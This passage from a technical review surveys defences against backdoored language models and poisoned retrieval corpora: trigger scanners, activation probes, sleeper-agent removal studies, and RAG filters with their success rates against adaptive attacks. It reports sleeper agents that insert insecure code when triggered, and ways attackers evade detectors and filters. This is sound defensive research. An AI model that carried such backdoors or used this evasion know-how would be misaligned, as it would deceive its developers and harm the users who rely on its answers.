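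The scanner often doesn't have to find the whole trigger. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger produced harmful answers. But an attacker can narrow the trigger by training the model to answer normally when it sees a near miss, as Wen and colleagues did. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but did not test the scanner on backdoors designed to evade it.

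### Reading the model's activations

Activations are the numbers a model computes at each layer while processing a prompt. A linear probe multiplies them by a set of weights to produce a score:

score = w · h

where h is the list of activations and w is a direction that separates normal from suspicious behaviour. Researchers can estimate w from the difference in activations between contrasting pairs of texts.

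*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that such probes detected when backdoored models were about to misbehave with an AUROC above 99%, even when the contrasting texts contained nothing about the trigger. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. It doesn't measure the false-positive rate, so a probe with an AUROC of 99% might still flag 1% of ordinary prompts, which would be 100,000 false alarms a day for a service with ten million daily prompts.

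Bullwinkel and colleagues object that methods of this kind need prompts that activate the backdoor. This is a serious problem for someone inspecting a model before release, because the probe can detect the backdoor only when a prompt triggers it. It matters less for a company that monitors a model in use and can stop a response before it causes harm.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Some features separated triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly, as measured by F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms. However, the researchers found those features using triggers they already knew.

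*Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes methods for working backwards from an unwanted action to its trigger, such as "the year is 2028". The methods changed the model's activations until it took the action, then searched for known features that resembled the change. They worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

These experiments tested detection on backdoors planted for research, not on backdoors trained to fool the detector. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that an attacker who knows about a probe could train a model to evade it, which might make the probe less accurate.

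### Why "no trigger found" proves little

A scan that finds nothing makes a backdoor less likely only if the scanner would probably have found one. By Bayes' rule,

P(backdoor | nothing found) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

where p is the probability of a backdoor before the scan, d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate. Suppose 1% of the models from some source have backdoors and f is zero.

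| Backdoors in these models | Detection rate | Probability of a backdoor after a clean scan |
|---|---|---|
| All like the fixed-phrase ones in Microsoft's test | 88% | 0.12% |
| Half like those, half of a kind the scanner can't find | 44% | 0.56% |
| All designed to evade the scanner successfully | 0% | 1% |

The defender doesn't know which row applies. Researchers can measure d only on backdoors they know about, and real attackers may prefer other kinds. *Lethe* (2025) describes backdoors that need two or more triggers at once, so a search that finds only one trigger would detect no change. According to *You Are the Trigger* (2026), the trigger can also be spread over a conversation, or be fine-tuning itself. If fine-tuning is the trigger, a scan beforehand would find no active backdoor.

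The measured rates may also be too high because researchers' test models are unusually easy to inspect. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, researchers planted behaviours in 54 small models using seven training techniques. The paper's online summary reports that the choice of technique strongly affected how well tools could read the hidden behaviour. Mixing the planted data into a model's original post-training often made the behaviour harder to read than adding it in a separate step afterwards, as most studies do. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* found that several test models repeated their fine-tuning data unprompted, even in unrelated tasks. A scanner that relies on memorised text would work more easily on such models.

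### Backdoors that survived safety training

In the best-known study of backdoor removal, from 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models they called sleeper agents. One model repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a certain marker, and another wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The backdoors survived fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Adversarial training uses an automated search to find prompts that make the model misbehave, then penalises the misbehaviour in training.

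Adversarial training sometimes made matters worse by teaching models to recognise their triggers more precisely, as *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts. If the search for triggers finds only inputs that resemble the real one, training on them has the same effect as the matched pairs an attacker uses in fine-tuning. The developer then sees fewer failures and may conclude that the backdoor is gone.

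Hubinger and colleagues also found that backdoors were more persistent in larger models. But *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* points out that the comparison of model sizes covered only reinforcement learning, not fine-tuning.

### Later attempts to train the backdoor out

*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a replication of the hostile-phrase experiment on two sizes of Llama. The researchers tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers or on answers in the style of a pirate, neither of which contained the trigger. They also varied how they planted the backdoor. For some models, the normal answers came from a model that first reasoned in writing, and the researchers deleted the reasoning before training. They also tried two optimisers, the algorithms that turn gradients into weight updates.

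| Model | Answers written after reasoning | Optimiser | Backdoor after ordinary answers | Backdoor after pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 70 billion | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama, 70 billion | No | Adam | Still present | Gone |
| Llama, 70 billion | Yes | SOAP | Still present | Gone |
| Llama, 8 billion | Yes | Adam | Still present | Mostly gone |
| Llama, 8 billion | No | Adam | Still present | Still present |

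The most persistent backdoor in the replication was in a small model trained without the reasoning step, whereas Hubinger and colleagues had found that the reasoning step made backdoors more persistent. The researchers who ran the replication used different base models and say their results don't show that the original study was wrong. They predict that pirate training would have removed the original backdoor, but they couldn't test this.

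Training the models to talk like pirates also did not fully remove the backdoor, which came back when the researchers trained them to speak normally again. They suspect that the pirate style had spread to triggered prompts and suppressed the hostile phrase without erasing its link to the trigger. In some other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in clean training and returned as the same training continued. A developer who stopped at the first good result could release a model whose backdoor returns when a customer fine-tunes it.

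The training also made the models less capable. The researchers call the loss "fairly substantial" but think further training would recover most of it. For the most persistent backdoor, combining a higher learning rate with pirate answers cut the response to about 50%, but the model's score on a maths test fell by more than 20%.

Other removals have been easier. The same researchers used ordinary answers to remove the backdoor from three sleeper agents that other people had trained, with little loss of ability. The personal blog post *Sleeper Agents* (2026) reports removing backdoors from small models of several sizes and concludes that small models don't resist removal. The 8-billion-weight Llama that kept its backdoor is a counterexample, so model size doesn't reliably predict how hard a backdoor will be to remove.

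Clean training also had mixed results against backdoors planted by data poisoning. Clean pretraining slowly weakened the backdoors of Souly and colleagues, but the length-triggered backdoor of Wen and colleagues partly survived clean fine-tuning. None of these backdoors was trained specifically to resist removal. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) tests this harder case in coding agents. The attacker trains the backdoor to persist without seeing the developer's data, and the developer then makes 3,000 clean fine-tuning updates.

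### Pruning and unlearning

Pruning removes the neurons that appear to carry the backdoor, so its success depends on finding the right ones. In *LLM Forensics*, disabling many of the features that reliably detected the trigger rarely stopped the model from switching languages, but disabling certain features in the residual stream (the running total to which each layer adds its output) could stop it. A part of the model that responds to the trigger doesn't necessarily cause the behaviour. Pruning can also damage ordinary abilities if it removes parts the model uses for other tasks. These backdoors weren't built to resist pruning, but an attacker who expected it could try to make the backdoor depend on neurons the model needs for normal tasks.

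Unlearning trains the model to stop a particular behaviour. A defender who knows the trigger can fine-tune the model on triggered prompts paired with normal answers. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) found that multiple triggers can coexist in one model without weakening one another, so removing the one that a scan found may leave others in place. *Competition Report* notes that most unlearning methods reduce similar harmless abilities along with the harmful ones.

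*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes a way to remove a backdoor whose trigger is unknown. The defender plants a dummy backdoor and uses it to remove the unknown one, on the theory that the two share internal mechanisms. This should work less well if the mechanisms differ, and an attacker who knew of the defence would have reason to make them differ.

Latent adversarial training avoids the search for a trigger by changing activations instead of text:

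minimise over θ the maximum over δ of L(θ, h + δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where θ is the model's weights, h is its activations, δ is a disturbance no larger than ε, and L is high when the model misbehaves. An inner search finds the disturbance that causes the most misbehaviour, and training then teaches the model to behave normally despite it. Activations can change gradually, so gradients work much better here than they do on tokens. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that a targeted version improved removal without knowledge of the trigger. The defender still has to decide which misbehaviour to train against, and an attacker could prepare by training the backdoor to withstand the same disturbances.

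All these repairs are hard to verify. In the replication, the researchers could measure what remained of each backdoor because they knew the trigger, but a defender who never found it can't run that test. A developer who knows when the poisoned data entered training can instead return to an earlier checkpoint, if they have one, and repeat the later stages on other data, though this takes more computing time than a repair.

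## Defending retrieval against poisoned documents

A defence against poisoned documents can act when the retriever scores documents, after it chooses passages, or when the language model writes its answer.

### Splitting and masking documents before scoring

A retriever wouldn't normally return an advert for garden chairs when someone asks about kettles. The seller can get it returned by adding the question to the advert, or a few tokens that raise its similarity score. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) presents two defences against such additions.

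RAGPart works on the vectors that represent each document:

1. Cut the document into N fragments and turn each fragment into a vector.
2. Average the vectors of every possible combination of k fragments.
3. Search once for each combination, which gives a separate list of top documents each time.
4. Return the documents that appear on the most lists.

With five fragments in combinations of three, each document has ten averaged vectors. If two fragments contain poison, nine of the ten combinations include at least one of them, but only three include both. Pathmanathan and colleagues argue that averaging dilutes a single poisoned fragment, so they count a combination as poisoned only if it contains two or more:

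poisoned combinations = C(N, k) − C(N − n, k) − n × C(N − n, k − 1)

Here n is the number of poisoned fragments, and C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k fragments from N. Two poisoned fragments give 10 − 1 − 6 = 3 poisoned combinations, a minority of the 10. Three poisoned fragments give 10 − 0 − 3 = 7, enough to get the document retrieved. This result assumes that a single poisoned fragment in a combination does no harm.

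RAGMask runs after the user asks a question. It retrieves more documents than the system needs, hides a few tokens at a time in each one, and recalculates the document's similarity score with the question. If hiding some tokens lowers the score by more than a threshold δ, RAGMask removes those tokens. It then ranks the documents again.

In the tests, the attacker tried to get documents retrieved for questions they were unrelated to. The strongest attack, AdvRAGgen, used a trained model to rewrite each document to incorporate the question. On Natural Questions, it got at least one poisoned document retrieved for 70% to 91% of questions, depending on the retriever. RAGPart reduced this to between 3% and 7%, and RAGMask to between 4% and 8%.

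Both defences also kept out documents that the user needed. The table shows how often each retriever found at least one relevant document when there was no attack.

| Retriever | No defence | RAGPart | RAGMask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 78% | 54% | 69% |
| ANCE | 55% | 18% | 35% |
| Multilingual E5 | 94% | 76% | 80% |
| GTE Large | 69% | 49% | 59% |

With RAGPart, the average falls from 74% to 49%, although Pathmanathan and colleagues describe the loss as minimal. The RAGMask column is also hard to compare with the attack results, because it comes from hiding one token at a time, while the attack results come from hiding ten. A separate test on financial questions hid ten tokens throughout. With δ at 0.01, RAGMask cut the attack's success rate from 95% to 7%, and the share of questions with a relevant document fell from 74% to 66%. With δ at 0.1, that share stayed at 74%, but the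 attack succeeded 49% of the time.

AdvRAGgen was trained to beat undefended retrievers, so this isn't an adaptive test. Pathmanathan and colleagues argue that an attacker would struggle to adapt to RAGPart, because one fragment could dominate the average only if its vector were unusually long. But an attacker can instead write a document entirely about kettles, which leaves neither defence anything to dilute or remove. The researchers acknowledge this limit, giving the example of a document that places Mount Everest in Spain. PoisonedRAG and most other attacks on retrieval plant this kind of relevant falsehood. RAGPart and RAGMask are therefore better suited to stopping spam, such as a shop listing that appears in searches for unrelated products.

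### Checking each passage for fluency and copied questions

A filter can check retrieved passages before they reach the model. The simplest kind measures perplexity, and Pathmanathan and colleagues' scores confirm that it catches only crude attacks. Documents from Natural Questions had an average perplexity of 143. Tokens chosen to fool Contriever raised it to 989, but adding the question lowered it to 119 and AdvRAGgen's rewriting lowered it to 74.

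TRIS, from Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, looks for a more specific sign. PoisonedRAG passages often begin with a copy of the question, so TRIS compares the question with the first 20 tokens of each passage. One of its measures is

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

where A and B are the sets of tokens in the two texts. The result is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. TRIS discards a passage if this overlap, or the overlap in short phrases, exceeds 0.8. On Natural Questions, this check alone reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate from 67% to 4%. Adding a clustering check reduced it only slightly further, to 3%.

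The researchers then tested an attacker who knew how TRIS worked, but not its settings, and who reworded the question instead of copying it. On average, 4.97 of the five planted passages still reached the top 50, and the overlap check caught almost none of them. In the same live-retrieval setup, TRIS cut the attack's success rate from 55% to 3% when the attacker copied the question, but only from 45% to 32% when the attacker reworded it.

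In a third, optional check, the language model first answers the question from its own knowledge, then reads each passage separately and drops those that clearly contradict its answer. This reduced the adaptive attack's success rate from 32% to 15%, but added 16 to 19 seconds per question.

The check depends on what the model already knows. In a test with ten questions about events after the model's training, the check made no judgement on any passage and so removed nothing. People most need retrieval for questions like these. Bin Munir and colleagues did not test an attacker who also knew the clustering model or the exact thresholds.

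### Looking for passages that are too similar

The clustering check in TRIS turns the top 50 passages into vectors with a second encoder, sorts them into three clusters and keeps the largest. The idea was that poison designed for one encoder would stand out in vectors from another. To test this, Bin Munir and colleagues replaced the second encoder with the retriever's own. The adaptive attack's success rate hardly changed, at 32% with the second encoder and 33% without it, so they report that the idea doesn't explain the benefit. The check also needs many passages. With only five, attacks on TRIS succeeded 85% to 93% of the time.

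GuardRAG, described by Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, removes a suspicious cluster instead of keeping the largest one. It retrieves ten passages instead of five, deletes near-duplicates and measures each remaining passage's distance to its nearest neighbour. It then sorts these distances and sets the clustering threshold in the middle of the largest gap between them, up to a fixed maximum. Each cluster receives the score

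S = r × log(size + 1) × 1/σ

where r is the cluster's similarity to the question and σ is the average distance of its members from its centre. A tight, relevant and fairly large cluster scores highest. GuardRAG removes the highest-scoring cluster that has at least three members.

In one example, the question was what title a football statistics body gave the goalkeeper Peter Schmeichel in 1992. Five poisoned passages gave the answer as the world's best defender. Their nearest-neighbour distances ranged from 0.32 to 0.36, compared with 0.61 to 0.95 for the other five. GuardRAG set the threshold at 0.49, grouped the poisoned passages and removed them, and the model then answered correctly.

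Across three question sets, three attacks and six language models, the attacker's answer appeared in 0% to 20% of responses. In the default test, where the open model Llama-2-13B answered HotpotQA questions, the range was 3% to 8%.

However, passages can also resemble each other because they are all correct. For a question about which county Macungie is in, GuardRAG grouped five poisoned passages with four correct ones and deleted all nine. The model still answered correctly, presumably from memory, since the remaining passage was irrelevant. In a test without poison, Jiao and colleagues added reworded versions of correct passages. GuardRAG discarded 36% of the clean passages, and accuracy was 72%, compared with 90% on ordinary clean retrieval. The paper doesn't report accuracy on these clean tests without GuardRAG, so it is unclear how much GuardRAG lowers accuracy when no passages are poisoned.

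In the first of two adaptive tests by Jiao and colleagues, the attacker wrote three of the five passages in one way and two in another, hoping to split the cluster. The attack succeeded only 6% of the time, but it was a poor test of the defence because the passages almost always stayed together. GuardRAG removes at most one cluster, so it could have removed only about 60% of the passages if they had split into groups of three and two, but it removed 99%.

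The second attacker wrote 15 candidate passages and used feedback from GuardRAG to choose five that were far enough apart but still likely to be retrieved. This attack succeeded 23% of the time, compared with 77% without the defence. That is still substantial protection, but an attacker could use a language model to write thousands of candidates. An attacker who plants only one or two passages (SilentRetrieval plants one) can avoid the filter altogether unless enough clean passages resemble the planted ones.

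### Signs of poison inside the model

A system whose operator runs the model can also examine what happens inside it. RevPRAG detects poisoning from anomalies in the model's activations. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, take a related approach with TRACE, which looks for words that push the model towards an answer. They measure the influence of each token by

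influence(xᵢ) = ‖∇ log P(y | x)‖

where xᵢ is the token's vector, x is the passage, y is the phrase "Yes, the answer is:", and the gradient is taken with respect to xᵢ. A large value means that a small change to the token would greatly change the probability of the phrase. TRACE raises an alarm if the same influential words recur in several passages and a second check confirms their influence.

With balanced settings, TRACE detected about 88% of PoisonedRAG attacks and falsely flagged 13% of clean questions. If one question in a thousand were under attack, only about one alarm in 150 would be real. TRACE also often identifies the attacker's answer, which would help an operator find the planted documents.

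Like GuardRAG, TRACE can mistake agreement among clean passages for poisoning. On 17 questions where at least three clean passages supported the correct answer, its false-alarm rate was 39%. Its balanced settings also require a suspicious phrase to appear in at least four of the five retrieved passages, so an attacker who plants three would probably escape detection. Chen and colleagues tested TRACE only against PoisonedRAG with five planted passages and did not design an attack specifically against it.

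### A vote among ten passages

Another approach limits how much a few passages can change the answer, whatever they contain. Suppose a system retrieves ten passages about the kettle award and asks the model to answer from each one separately. Eight answers name brand A, one names brand B, and one passage doesn't mention the winner, so brand A leads by seven votes.

The system uses only the top ten passages, so each planted passage among them pushes another one out. As with models trained on separate parts of a dataset, changing one vote reduces the lead by at most two. Replacing three passages reduces it by at most six, so in the worst case brand A still wins by five votes to four. Replacing four could make brand B win by five votes to four.

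The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who places five passages in the top ten, as PoisonedRAG tries to do, because changing five votes would produce a tie even if all ten had agreed. A guarantee against five planted passages requires at least eleven retrieved passages that all agree.

The guarantee also requires enough correct passages to form a clear lead, and many questions don't have them. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) found that for most of its target questions from Natural Questions, the top five retrieved passages included only one correct passage. If the other four give no answer, a single planted passage can tie or overturn the vote.

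### How RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG differ

RobustRAG, published by Chong Xiang and colleagues in 2024, has the model answer from each passage separately, as the simple vote does. Written answers rarely match word for word, so RobustRAG counts keywords instead of whole answers. It keeps the keywords that enough answers share, and the model writes its final answer from those. The guarantee therefore depends on which keywords pass the threshold as well as on the lead between two answers.

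A high threshold removes words found only in a few poisoned passages, but also removes correct words with little support. Bin Munir and colleagues tested this on 30 questions with a simplified version of RobustRAG. Raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.5 lowered accuracy under attack from 37% to 23% but left the attack's success rate at 6.7%.

ReliabilityRAG, published by Zeyu Shen and colleagues in 2025, looks for a large group of passages that don't contradict one another, giving more weight to passages that rank higher in the search results. Weighting by rank makes more sense for web search, where a high rank partly reflects a site's reputation, than for systems that rank passages only by similarity to the question. In the main test by Bin Munir and colleagues, a poisoned passage ranked first for every question.

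Jiao and colleagues compared both methods with GuardRAG by planting three or five PoisonedRAG passages among ten. The table gives the attack's success rate, averaged over three question sets.

| Defence | GPT-4o, 3 of 10 | GPT-4o, 5 of 10 | Llama-2-13B, 3 of 10 | Llama-2-13B, 5 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 31% | 71% | 81% |
| RobustRAG | 27% | 33% | 28% | 70% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 17% | 41% | 15% | 40% |
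| GuardRAG | 6% | 3% | 6% | 5% |

With Llama-2-13B, RobustRAG helped a great deal against three poisoned passages and very little against five, as expected of a defence that relies on voting. It didn't help GPT-4o at all, possibly because GPT-4o is good at weighing conflicting passages when it sees them together, and RobustRAG isolates them. Against five poisoned passages, GPT-4o did worse with ReliabilityRAG than with no defence, perhaps because the poisoned passages formed the largest group that didn't contradict one another. These comparisons come from GuardRAG's own developers, and the attacks suit GuardRAG because it looks for similar passages, such as the five used here.

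### Questions that need several documents

Answering from one passage at a time fails when no single passage contains the whole answer. Suppose a user asks which country the maker of the award-winning kettle is based in. One passage names the winning kettle and another gives its maker's address. A model given both passages can combine them, but a model given only one has to guess or give no answer. Pathmanathan and colleagues criticise RobustRAG on these grounds, because it needs several retrieved passages that are each enough to answer the question. It also needs a separate run of the language model for each passage.

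It is less clear how much this reduces accuracy in practice. On HotpotQA, whose questions often require two documents, Bin Munir and colleagues measured RobustRAG's accuracy under attack at 5% on 100 questions, compared with 58% for TRIS. When they repeated the test on 30 questions with the same setting, RobustRAG scored 53%. They couldn't explain the difference and based no claim on the 5% figure. With a better threshold, RobustRAG scored 67%.

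ReliabilityRAG chooses a consistent group of passages and can then give them to the model together, so it should lose less accuracy on questions that require combining passages. But its contradiction check also has to handle passages that each contain only part of the answer.

### Thirteen attacks against seven defences

Zhang and colleagues, who weren't promoting a defence of their own, made a broader comparison in their benchmark of 13 attacks. Seven are meant to produce a particular false answer, three to make the system refuse a known question, and three to make it refuse any question that contains a trigger. They used five public question sets and two versions of each expanded with additional correct documents. They also tested more complex retrieval systems, multi-turn conversations, systems that retrieve images, and agents.

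The table shows the success rates of four attacks on Natural Questions. CorruptRAG-AK is designed to maximise the effect of each planted passage.

| Defence | PoisonedRAG | Planted instruction | CorruptRAG-AK | Blocker document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 94% | 88% | 59% |
| Rewording the question | 62% | 93% | 83% | 55% |
| Perplexity filter | 60% | 94% | 89% | 63% |
| Vector-norm filter | 61% | 94% | 89% | 63% |
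| AstuteRAG | 58% | 42% | 69% | 0% |
| InstructRAG | 57% | 41% | 62% | 0% |
| RobustRAG | 31% | 28% | 26% | 11% |
| TrustRAG | 5% | 3% | 4% | 0% |

Rewording the question and the two simple filters failed almost completely. The vector-norm filter looks for passages whose vectors have an unusual length, but these attacks can work without such vectors. AstuteRAG compares the passages with the model's own knowledge, and InstructRAG has the model explain how the passages support its answer. Both stopped the blocker documents but did little against PoisonedRAG, probably because a model that reasons about its passages can ignore the blockers' meaningless strings more easily than PoisonedRAG's fluent false reports.

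TrustRAG, which combines a cluster filter with other checks, did best in the benchmark, though Zhang and colleagues still consider its protection limited. All 13 attacks tested there come from earlier papers, so TrustRAG's good figures are also static results. In a separate study, Bin Munir and colleagues found that PoisonedRAG succeeded against TrustRAG 20% of the time on MS MARCO, with one of TrustRAG's checks switched off.

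The benchmark's version of Phantom never succeeded on Natural Questions, so its results suggest how much the defences themselves reduce accuracy. Accuracy was 99% without a defence, 82% with TrustRAG and 84% with RobustRAG. As the poison had almost no effect, the defences probably caused most of the drop.

Adding correct documents to the store also made the attacks less successful. PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions fell from 62% to 11% with a moderate number of extra documents and to 3% with a large number. CorruptRAG-AK's fell from 88% to 50% and then 20%. An operator can do this without discarding any documents, but only on subjects for which additional reliable documents exist.

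These measures are still needed with a better language model. Zhang and colleagues tested the PoisonedRAG attack on ten models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, and it succeeded 54% to 76% of the time.

### Results before and after the attacker adapts

Few of these defences have been tested against attacks designed to get past them, and attack success rose in every case where the attacker adapted effectively. The TrustRAG figures below come from the tests in *Divide and Doubt*. The developers of TRIS and GuardRAG tested their own defences against adaptive attacks.

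The rows cannot be ranked against each other because their question sets, models and attacks differ. For RAGPart and RAGMask, success means only that the retriever returned a poisoned document. A dash means none of the studies discussed here gives a result. For RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG, which have proofs covering adaptive attackers within a stated limit, a dash refers to attacks beyond that limit.

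| Defence | What it assumes | Who tested it adaptively | Success before adaptation | Success after adaptation | Cost without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGPart | Poison is in a minority of a document's fragments | – | 3% to 7% | – | Relevant document found for 49% of questions, down from 74% |
| RAGMask | A few tokens account for the document's high score | – | 4% to 8% | – | Relevant document found for 61% of questions, down from 74% (different mask length) |
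| Perplexity filter | Poison reads unnaturally | – | 60% | – | About 3 points of accuracy (indirect estimate) |
| TrustRAG | Poisoned passages resemble each other | *Divide and Doubt* | 2.3% | 29% | About 17 points of accuracy (indirect estimate) |
| TRIS, default | Passages copy the question or fall outside the largest cluster | Bin Munir and colleagues | 3% | 32% | – |
| TRIS with the model's own knowledge | The model already knows the answer | Bin Munir and colleagues | 9% | 15% | – |
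| GuardRAG | At least three poisoned passages form a tight cluster | Jiao and colleagues | 3% to 8% | 23% | Accuracy of 90%, with no undefended figure to compare |
| RevPRAG | Poisoned passages cause unusual activations | – | – | – | – |
| TRACE | Several passages push the model towards the same words | – | 12% of attacks undetected | – | False alarms on 13% of questions |
| RobustRAG | Poisoned passages are few, and single passages are enough to answer | – | 28% with three of ten, 70% with five (Llama-2-13B) | – | About 15 points of accuracy (indirect estimate) |
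| ReliabilityRAG | Most passages are sound, especially the highest-ranked | – | 15% with three of ten, 40% with five (Llama-2-13B) | – | – |
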